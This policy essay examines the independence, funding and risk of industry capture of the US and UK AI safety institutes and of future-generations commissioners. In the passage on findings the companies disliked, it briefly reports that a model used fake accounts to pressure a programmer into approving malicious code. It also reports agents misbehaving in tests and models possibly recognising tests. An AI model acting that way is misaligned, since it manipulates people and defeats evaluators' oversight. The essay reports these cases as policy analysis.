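Good testing achieves little if a minister can withhold the results. The temptation to do so is probably strongest with long-run harms, because a government that hides a warning about the 2060s will be out of office long before anybody notices. A guardian of people not yet born therefore needs more protection from its own government than most advisers do.

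Independence is hard to observe, because political pressure that works usually leaves no record. It is easier to see how much room ministers have to apply such pressure. Five checks cover most of this:

1. Who appoints the head of the body, and who can remove them?
2. Who sets the budget?
3. Who does the body report to?
4. Can it publish its findings without permission?
5. Does it have to answer to the legislature?

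The last check, regular questioning by legislators, makes the body answerable to them as well, but it also helps protect the body from ministers. The head can use the sessions to raise complaints about ministers, and ministers who expect the questioning have more reason not to interfere with the findings.

| Check | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | Welsh commissioner | Hungarian ombudsman (from 2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
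| Who appoints and removes the head | Commerce Department, with White House involvement | The government | Welsh ministers, for a single seven-year term | Parliament, by a two-thirds majority, for six years |
| Who sets the budget | Congress, plus a loan from a fund the executive runs | Ministers | Welsh ministers | Parliament |
| Who it reports to | Formally the director of NIST; informally a White House office | Cabinet Office ministers and the prime minister | No minister directs the work | Parliament |
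| Whether it can publish without permission | No; officials paused its reports in June 2026 | It publishes often, but has no legal right to | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it must answer to the legislature | No regular duty, though Congress can ask questions | No duty of its own; ministers answer for it | Yes, through reports and committee hearings | Yes, through a yearly report |

The two future-generations bodies are much more independent of ministers and security agencies than the two AI safety institutes, although neither future-generations body has ever had to contradict a government about a frontier AI model.

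### How commissioners get their jobs and money

Hungary had the strongest arrangement. The president nominated the ombudsman and two-thirds of parliament had to agree, so a government would normally need opposition votes to appoint an ally. The rule no longer gave that protection after the 2010 election, when one alliance won two-thirds of the seats.

Wales relies more on the good behaviour of ministers, who choose the commissioner and fund the office. The main safeguard is the commissioner's single seven-year term, which is longer than a Senedd term. Because commissioners cannot be reappointed, they have no reason to please ministers in the hope of a second term.

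Sophie Howe's record suggests that a commissioner appointed by ministers can act independently of them. She had advised two Labour first ministers before a Labour government made her the first commissioner. Such appointments tend to make opposition parties suspicious, but she went on to oppose that government's M4 relief road. Her successor, Derek Walker, has sharply criticised in public the way ministers set budgets, and his office is still funded. Its budget is small, though, and a government that wanted a quieter commissioner could leave it unchanged for a few years while costs rose.

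### The American centre loses its independence

The American institute had much less protection. It began 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created. In February, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, there were reports of coming layoffs at NIST, its parent agency. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department replied when Fortune (2025) asked about them. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, told the magazine that the layoffs would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security.

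On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would continue as CAISI, with a partly new purpose. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he explained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been justified as national security. CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in government. It would still test models, but its evaluations would be unclassified, and it would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

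Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson was largely right about the testing, which continued. But a single cabinet secretary had rewritten the institute's purpose in a press statement, and could have changed it more drastically. British ministers have similar freedom. Kyle announced AISI's change of name at a conference in Munich and wrote to the chair of the relevant Commons committee ten days later.

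In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's director, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In the department's milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked Chris Fall instead, and the only reason quoted is a change of direction.

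The administration was hostile to Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Whichever account of the removal is right, Burns had no fixed term, and nobody had to show that he had done anything wrong.

#### Benchmarking goes to the security agencies

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, and the cybersecurity agency defends civilian ones. The NSA's director decides which models are capable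 enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

The order does not mention CAISI. The three bodies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, and several White House officials. The commerce secretary's role was a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which found no such role in the equivalent part of a May draft.

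One argument for this division of labour is that the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a small civilian office does. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it doesn't affect CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons. But the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and it sometimes gains by keeping a software flaw to itself. Its measurements will also be secret, so outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether somebody changed it to suit a particular company.

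#### The instruction to stop publishing

A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

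The instruction came as officials worried that criminals could use models like Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The worry is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's strengths could help an attacker choose which model to use. But it is a better reason to edit reports than to stop them. AISI had published its results on Mythos Preview that spring, including how often the model succeeded, without giving attackers a method to follow.

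Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on grounds of national competition. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed to CAISI's reports warning American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those reports came out in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026, before the instruction.

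CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so reports on Chinese models did not stop completely. That assessment looks like an exception, because in November the Associated Press was still describing CAISI's publishing as stopped. The exception is also convenient, because if reports on foreign models are published and reports on American ones aren't, readers will see a list of faults in Chinese products and nothing about the models most Americans use.

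#### Fall leaves and the White House moves in

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, also became CAISI's acting director, and he still held that post in November. MeriTalk counted this as the second change of leadership in three months. A three-month appointment may have been planned, but that would be odd for an office that depends on long relationships with developers.

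The centre took its current name, CAISSI, that autumn, as new people took charge of AI policy. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies, would lead a group including the vice-president and the treasury secretary.

On 12 October the news site The Information, citing unnamed officials, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the story. One of the unnamed officials said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. That would explain why Cairncross was giving it instructions in June, and why Budd wrote to those two men and only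 copied in Lutnick.

The latest account is an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, also unnamed, said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions. Neither report establishes that the three officials have moved, but the two accounts are consistent.

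The informality of the reporting line is arguably worse than the line itself. If CAISSI formally belonged to the White House, Congress would know whom to question, and a document might set out what the White House could ask for. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but because the line is informal, the officials who formally answer for the centre may not be the ones who decided to stop them.

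### The case for being close to the president

The administration gives coordination as its reason. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. After the June instruction, a spokeswoman had similarly called AI policy a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies.

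Events in June support this. Lutnick cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but Transformer found that none of this made much difference. The decision came out of a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. CAISI had only a marginal role in the discussion, even though its own parent department signed the order.

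So an institute several layers down in a standards agency can be technically excellent and have almost no effect. Some people quoted by the Associated Press think that moving closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since about a third of its 2026 budget is a loan from a fund for improving federal computer systems, and a loan is a poor way to fund permanent staff.

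The timing weakens this argument. If The Information's source is right, two White House officials had been invited to help run the centre since about April. During those months it lost two directors and most of its public voice, and its evaluations counted for little in the biggest decision the government had made about an AI model. The centre was already close enough to power for powerful people to tell it what to do, but it had no assurance that they would listen to it.

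Lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to another department, such as Energy, War or State. One reason is that Commerce's job is to promote economic growth, which may sometimes conflict with saying that an American product is dangerous. Energy has supercomputers and national security expertise, and War has knowledge of military uses. But each department has its own interests, and it would be no harder for the new secretary to silence the centre.

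### AISI, the prime minister and Parliament

AISI is at least as close to its government as CAISSI is, but has fared much better. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office said she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, so there is still some overlap, though less than before. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister.

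AISI also has links with the security agencies. In September 2025 its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

An adviser who helps to run AISI can explain a test result to the prime minister the same afternoon, without waiting for a memo to pass through a department. But advisers also help to shape policy, and Leung's work for the prime minister covered economic growth as well as security. If AISI's results had suggested that a policy she had helped to shape was a mistake, she would have shared responsibility for both the results and the policy. There is no sign that she suppressed anything, but outsiders would have to trust her because they could not check.

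AISI is more distant from Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee wanted to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of work, but the meeting went unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, calling the evidence central to finishing the inquiry and asking for an answer by 15 September. He sent a copy to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who presumably had more power to speed up the process.

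Disorganisation may explain the delay better than evasion does. The new prime minister broke up AISI's department that July, and AISI was also dealing with agents that had misbehaved in its own tests. MPs did hear about AISI's work on the day Byrne wrote, but from a minister. Narayan's written statement to the Commons, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), reported how quickly AISI had found cyber abilities to be growing and described the summer's incidents with AI agents, including AISI's own. A minister was therefore informing Parliament about an accident at a body that ministers run, while a committee was still waiting to question that body.

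AISI gave evidence on 13 October, five weeks after the letter, on a panel with senior officials. British civil servants speak to committees on behalf of their ministers, so AISI's staff could explain their tests but could not easily say that the government was ignoring them. According to Byrne, officials admitted at the session that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", which the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales could have said without being asked.

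AISI sometimes advises in public. On 29 November its directors sent the prime minister a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office published it the next day, and AISI also put it on its own website. This is better than private advice because Parliament can later ask what Burnham did about it. But Burnham's office was willing to publish this letter, and AISI has no right to publish one that he would prefer to keep private.

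Another government can also interfere with AISI. The White House wanted US agencies to review new American models first, and its request to developers that autumn deprived AISI of 17 days of access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. No change to AISI's relationship with British ministers would have prevented this. Its closeness to the prime minister may even have helped, since a prime minister can raise such a problem with the White House and an independent commissioner probably can't.

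### Does distance cost a guardian its influence?

The comparison so far suggests that being close to ministers gives a body more influence, at least over decisions they make quickly. The prime minister listens to AISI, which received extra money in October, three months after the decision to move it to the centre of government. The summer's incidents may explain the money just as well, but proximity can't have hurt. The Welsh commissioner is much freer to speak but has mostly failed to change how ministers spend money.

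However, the Welsh comparison doesn't separate the effect of distance from government from the effects of expertise and subject. Ministers had strong reasons to protect hospital treatment from cuts, and would have had the same reasons if the commissioner had been closer to them. The American example shows that a body can lose its distance without gaining influence. The benefits of closeness depend on who is in office, which makes it a poor arrangement for a guardian that has to protect people under dozens of future governments.

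Distance also matters less than it first seems, because a body can pass some of the five checks and fail others. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, has roughly the access of an insider. It works with Treasury officials before every budget, and ministers build their plans around its numbers. But an act of 2011 gives it discretion over its forecasts, and MPs on the Treasury Committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of its leaders. Chancellors often dislike its forecasts, but they can't order it to stop publishing them.

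AISI could have something similar without leaving the Cabinet Office. A Commons committee could approve its director and any decision to remove one. AISI could also have a duty to publish a version of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release, unless a minister declared in a signed notice that a report existed and that publishing it would be dangerous. The minister could keep the details secret, but Parliament would know how many reports had been withheld and could ask the committee that oversees the intelligence agencies to read them in private.

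A rule like this would have made the American pause much more awkward, since Cairncross or somebody else would have had to sign a notice for every report. It would do less against subtler pressure, such as a quiet suggestion that AISI test something else this month. It might also make ministers less willing to share their plans with AISI's staff, because people are more guarded with an adviser who has to publish. Some loss of openness seems worth accepting, because private advice helps future people only while the minister who receives it is willing to act, and later governments can still use a published finding.

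## The influence of AI companies

The companies an AI safety institute tests can capture it even if ministers do not interfere. A duty to publish would make it harder for a minister to suppress a finding, but it would do little about a company that never sends its model for testing. It also would not help if an institute avoided awkward questions because it wanted access to the next model.

### How an industry steers a public body

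In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, which was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to take the railways' view increasingly as it got older. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes the letter as a founding text for scholars of capture.

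Most of the ways an industry steers a public body are legal. Companies can donate to politicians, pay for a post that an office couldn't otherwise afford, or threaten a lawsuit or a political campaign. They usually know more about their products than any official does, and can choose which facts to release. Staff who move between an industry and its overseer bring useful knowledge, but an official who hopes for an industry job has a reason not to offend potential employers. Officials and industry staff who attend the same events and use the same vocabulary may also come to share assumptions without noticing, which James Kwak, a contributor to the book, calls cultural capture.

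*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than governments do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their ignorance ask for expert help, often from these dominant companies.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also deal with a single industry. In the closing chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter note that single-industry regulators have become far less common with the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation. A food inspector who falls out with one bakery still has thousands of others to inspect, but AISI would lose much of its work if three or four companies stopped cooperating.

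### What counts as proof

Critics often allege capture whenever a company gets what it wants. Carpenter and Moss think this is too quick, because a good policy can also suit an industry. They expect anyone who makes the charge to do three things:

1. Define the public interest, in a way that argument or evidence could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
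3. Show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

By this standard, even Olney's letter proves little, because it is only a prediction about the commission by a lawyer with a stake in the matter. Carpenter and Moss's best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline industry, but even there they find the evidence of industry action incomplete. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and doubts that any case indisputably meets it.

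A demanding standard of proof is right for accusations, since a false one could destroy a useful institute. It is less suitable for deciding which precautions to build into an institution. Judges, for example, step aside from cases that involve their relatives, although nobody has proved that they would be biased. People not yet born have even more reason to want such precautions, because they can't correct a captured guardian after the evidence comes in.

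Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry makes a public body less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the body were abolished or completely replaced. An AI safety institute that softened its reports but still got dangerous weaknesses fixed would be weakly captured. If its reassurance persuaded a government to allow a release it would otherwise have stopped, the public could be worse off than with no institute at all.

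### What policy experts saw in 2024

Early theorists of regulatory capture expected companies to seek strict rules that would keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules or enforcement weakened. Experts on American AI policy worry more about corrosive capture.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke mainly to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with experts working in Europe, and the researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They gave the interviewees a table of possible routes of influence and asked which mattered most at the time. These were the most common answers:

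| Route | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shape which problems officials discuss, for example by warning that regulation would help China win a race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials in private, at dinners and at panels |
| Influence over academia | 10 | Fund research centres and provide computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts, or share only flattering examples |
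| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Pay for sponsored content and co-host events |

Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were already important. The interviewees disagreed about staff moving between government and industry. Some saw no major problem, while others expected one once there were rules that former officials could help companies interpret.

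Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. They named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on a definition of the public interest, though preventing harm came up in 15 interviews. The ranking of routes of industry influence is based on how many people mentioned each one, which is a poor measure of how much it changes policy. The sample was also small and not random, and the interviews took place before the US, Britain or the EU were enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

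A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), found 249 cases that fit one of 27 patterns of capture in 100 news articles from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits. The most common cases involved either narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" or companies breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning. The prominence of narratives is consistent with the interviews. But these cases are press reports that match a pattern, and many would fail Carpenter and Moss's standard. For example, a company that says a rule will slow innovation may believe it, and may be right.

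### Who withheld the models?

For an AI safety institute, serving the public interest could mean testing the models most likely to cause serious or lasting harm and reporting the results accurately to people who can act on them. Evidence of capture would then be less demanding tests, neglected subjects or toned-down reports, along with signs that companies had caused them.

AI companies have power over AISI mainly because they can stop sending it models. In early September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. It was the first Anthropic model AISI had missed, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

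Two weeks later, a different explanation emerged. The White House had asked for the US to test new American models before the UK AI Security Institute did. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had already said that it was working with the US government to give more foreign partners access to Mythos 5.1. The request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September, as Kelly reported.

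Someone who alleged on 9 September that a company had captured AISI could have pointed to a plausible motive and obvious damage to AISI's work, but would probably have blamed the wrong party. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had described how the administration was choosing which companies could use new American models. After the White House reportedly reversed its request in October, the British AI minister said AISI would keep its early access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

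A company could withdraw AISI's access to its models for its own reasons. AISI's staff know this, so they might soften a report without being threatened, and the change would leave no trace. In 2024 MPs asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested, Computer Weekly reported, but ministers still don't give regular updates. Without a list of the tests AISI has run and the requests for access that companies have refused, outsiders can't check whether companies punish criticism or whether AISI becomes less critical after losing access.

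### Staff and shared work

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has hired heavily from the companies it tests. It hired Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team. In mid-2026 the institute said that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. There are few other places to learn how to test a frontier model. But AISI pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so its staff could probably earn more by going back.

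People also move from government to the companies. In September 2026 the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic while Clifford was chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, did not work for AISI, but the case illustrates how small the pool of people is.

Before AISI existed, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) examined the backgrounds of people in its predecessor and warned of undue influence from private interests and effective altruism. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of them worry that AI could end humanity. In 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The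 committee thought the government's approach to AI had become too focused on a narrow view of safety.

A person's background may suggest a motive, but it doesn't show what they did in office. Even the motive is unclear, since some people leave AI companies because they think the companies are reckless. The subtler risk is that former developers share an outlook. They may readily ask how to make a model safer but seldom ask whether anyone should build it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that technical framing turns a political question into a specialist discipline and excludes other groups. That worry is fair for an institute with mostly technical staff, even if no company intended this effect.

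Cooperation also involves the testers in the companies' own work. AISI's red team helps companies' safety teams improve how they train and monitor their models, according to *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice. This probably makes the models safer, but an institute that helped design a safeguard may be reluctant to find that it fails. For a similar reason, accounting rules limit the consulting that auditors can do for companies they audit.

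CAISI's roles are more awkward to combine, because it tests the industry's products and is also its main contact in government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI plan. The renegotiation looks more like a result of political direction than of company pressure. The White House also removed a director who had worked at Anthropic, which is hard to describe as capture by the AI industry, though it could have pleased Anthropic's rivals.

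ABC News reported that some critics fear CAISI will mute its findings in deference to the industry. The pause in its public reports benefits any company with embarrassing results. But accounts of the pause attribute it to White House officials, so evidence that companies were involved is lacking.

### Why OpenAI wants a stronger centre

According to ABC News, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. OpenAI may be acting in the public interest, since the centre is short of both. It could also have a legitimate commercial reason, because better testing makes an accident with a rival's model less likely, and such an accident might lead to harsh rules for all AI companies.

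Companies may also have a motive that Olney would have recognised. If a respected body tests models but can't block their release, a company can say that the government already supervises AI, which weakens the case for a regulator that could stop it from selling a model.

Both motives would lead OpenAI to ask for a bigger budget. Its position on compulsory powers would be better evidence of its motive. A company that wanted effective oversight would presumably accept a legal duty to submit models, while one that preferred a weak overseer would support the budget and lobby against the duty. OpenAI's public statements might not be enough to tell, because Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

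OpenAI's request is not evidence of regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard. The company clearly tried to influence policy, but more testing serves the public interest unless the money comes with weaker tests or replaces a stronger law.

### Findings the companies disliked

AISI has repeatedly published results that an institute captured by AI companies might have wanted to withhold. These include the weaknesses it found in every system's safeguards and the Mythos 5 incident in July, when the model used fake accounts to pressure a programmer into approving its malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic agreed with AISI that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had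 become better at recognising a test.

The disagreement is better evidence of independence than the finding, because Anthropic had accepted the finding. The disagreement was public by late October, within weeks of AISI regaining access to new models, when AISI had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company.

Other results are weaker evidence that the institutes are independent of AI companies. A report that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking might alarm the public, but it also advertises the model's abilities. CAISI risked little by publishing criticisms of DeepSeek's models, since it does not depend on a Chinese company for early access. Outsiders also cannot know how many findings the institutes chose not to publish.

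AISI has also had strict rules about shares, at least for its chair. When the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of its predecessor in June 2023, he held investments in four companies directly within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) records that he disposed of the first three at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from later events. He also arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. Hogarth agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with outside interests. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but had to stay out of its investment decisions about companies within AISI's scope.

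The evidence doesn't establish that AI companies have captured either institute. It is more reassuring about AISI, which has criticised the companies it depends on, than about CAISSI, which now publishes too little for outsiders to judge.

### Are future-generations bodies safer?

AI companies have little reason to try to influence a future-generations body, because none of these bodies can delay a model or fine a developer. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has therefore never had to resist determined pressure from an AI company, so nobody knows how well the office would do so.

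The commissioner's office's lack of technical staff would be a weakness. Wei and colleagues heard that companies sometimes help pay for government posts that have no other funding. Such a small office might find it hard to refuse a free AI expert.

Other organised groups have more reason to take an interest. Carpenter and Moss note that unions or activists can also capture a public body if they value something, such as safety or the environment, more than the public does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies might try to sway a central AI regulator because AI threatens their economic interests. For example, a lawyers' association could tell a commissioner that future generations deserve human lawyers, and some members would sincerely believe it.

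The Welsh commissioner's office has sided with conservation groups over the M4 relief road and has promoted the real living wage. The office may have been captured by campaigners, or it may have agreed with them. It is almost impossible to tell which, because its mandate is broad enough that many causes can count as improving well-being.

The public bodies that the commissioner advises may have more influence over the office than campaigners do. They ask for its help hundreds of times a year, and it needs their cooperation to get anything done. This gives the office a reason to recommend what those bodies already plan to do.

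If the commissioner gained a role in AI policy, the office would lose any protection it gets from being ignored. A commissioner who could see AISI's findings and publicly oppose a release would be worth lobbying. Companies, their rivals and campaigners would all offer different briefings. The office would need its own rules on conflicts of interest before taking on such a role.

### What the safeguards would cost

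A legal right to test models would stop companies from punishing criticism by withholding access. The loss of trust that the Tony Blair Institute fears is a reason to give this right to a separate regulator instead of AISI. But lobbyists would have more to gain from influencing that regulator than they now have from influencing AISI.

The Tony Blair Institute wants Parliament to leave details of AI law, such as thresholds and reporting formats, to expert authorities, because AI changes too fast for legislation. This seems right, but it moves important decisions to technical meetings where company experts have the greatest advantage. Ministers could require the authorities to publish their reasons each time they relax a threshold, though this would cause some delay.

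Rules on shares cost the public fairly little, but they may deter good recruits. A researcher who joined AISI on Hogarth's terms would give up any later gains on a former employer's shares. Limits on future jobs could deter even more people. Suppose AISI had 100 testers, a fifth of them left each year, and each leaver had to wait a year before joining an AI company. AISI would have to fund about 20 extra salaries to pay them during the wait, or fewer people would apply. A lighter rule would stop new recruits from testing their former employer's models for a year or two. AISI would lose some inside knowledge, but the recruits could still test other companies' models.

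Publishing records of meetings, agreements and refused tests would cost little money, though companies might become more guarded. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough by itself. It works better when somebody uses the information. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked developers in October about their work with AISI, and its MPs could have asked better questions with a published list of refusals.

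Birhane and colleagues point to the tobacco, drug and oil industries, where campaigners have called for binding rules on contact between companies and government. Strict rules of this kind would make AISI's work impossible, since testers have to talk to developers. AISI could instead let its testers discuss models with companies but keep them out of meetings where the companies lobby. The policy staff at those meetings would then understand less of the technical detail.

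Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical staff in government and more access for civil society groups. Technical staff cost money, and one interviewee thought they make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which could be a benefit or a subtle form of influence. Testers don't have time to consult more groups in the weeks before a release, but consultation would be more practical when a government is setting general limits on risk.

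Many interviewees thought targeted rules could do little to fix shared outlook. Hiring people from more varied backgrounds might help. For AISI, that could mean training people who have never worked for an AI company, such as biologists, engineers from other industries and former safety inspectors. They would be slower at first, and some would leave for AI companies once AISI had trained them.

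## How long such bodies last

Training testers at AISI will be worthwhile only if AISI still exists in a few years, and people born in 2100 need a guardian that lasts much longer. Politicians can get rid of a public body without abolishing it, by leaving its top job empty, as happened in Israel, or by making its head answer to somebody else, as happened in Hungary. The Israeli and Hungarian offices were both powerful, but neither lasted six years in its original form.

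### Israel leaves the job empty

The Israeli office began with a private bill from Yosef Lapid, who led a small secular-liberal party. Lapid wanted an institution with authority over both parliament and ministers, according to *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024), a student thesis based partly on interviews with one senior official each from the Israeli and Welsh offices. The governing coalition accepted only a weaker version, an office inside parliament, which the Knesset approved in March 2001.

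The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016) includes a translation of the law. Knesset staff sent every bill to the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, who picked out those that mattered to future generations. The committee handling such a bill had to invite him and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of his opinion then went to the whole Knesset with the bill.

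Shoham could delay a bill but not defeat it, so *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) overstates this power by calling it a veto. Delay was still a serious threat to a bill with a deadline, such as a budget. Shoham wrote that a commissioner who used the power "risks drawing antagonism from all sides" (quoted in Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *Knesset Commission for Future Generations*, 2017). He rarely invoked it, and only behind the scenes. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) reports that he once informally threatened officials with a delay to speed up a law bringing disabled children into ordinary schools.

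With up to four staff and about €400,000 a year, the office worked on 273 issues and wrote 145 position papers. It also launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. According to Kopča, the average Knesset member proposed about ten bills in the same period and got two or three passed. The comparison overstates Shoham's success, because his total includes amendments to existing laws. Even so, an unelected official was changing the law far more often than most elected members, and some of them probably disliked that.

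Members complained about the cost of the office and its authority to interfere in their work. One objected that it had gone beyond supplying facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Others seem to have liked it. Shoham's former deputy, Nira Lamay Rachlevsky, told Kopča that committee members appreciated the office's help because they wanted to produce good bills. Three early attempts to abolish the office had little chance of passing. A fourth bill's author argued that every law should look after future generations anyway, so taxpayers didn't need to pay for a separate office.

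Cost is a weak explanation for closing an office of about five people. The complaint about authority is more convincing, since members would hardly have objected to spending so little on an office they valued.

Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, and the Speaker never appointed a successor. The law set a timetable for choosing one, but only "if at all possible". Shoham and Kurre (2021), in *Institutions for a Sustainable Future*, date the commission's work from 2001 to 2006, as do Jones and colleagues. Sources disagree about when the Knesset formally abolished the office. Kopča says 2007, while Rose and Hoffmann say 2010. 2006 is the right date for measuring how long the guardian lasted, because nobody did the job afterwards.

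### Hungary gives its ombudsman a superior

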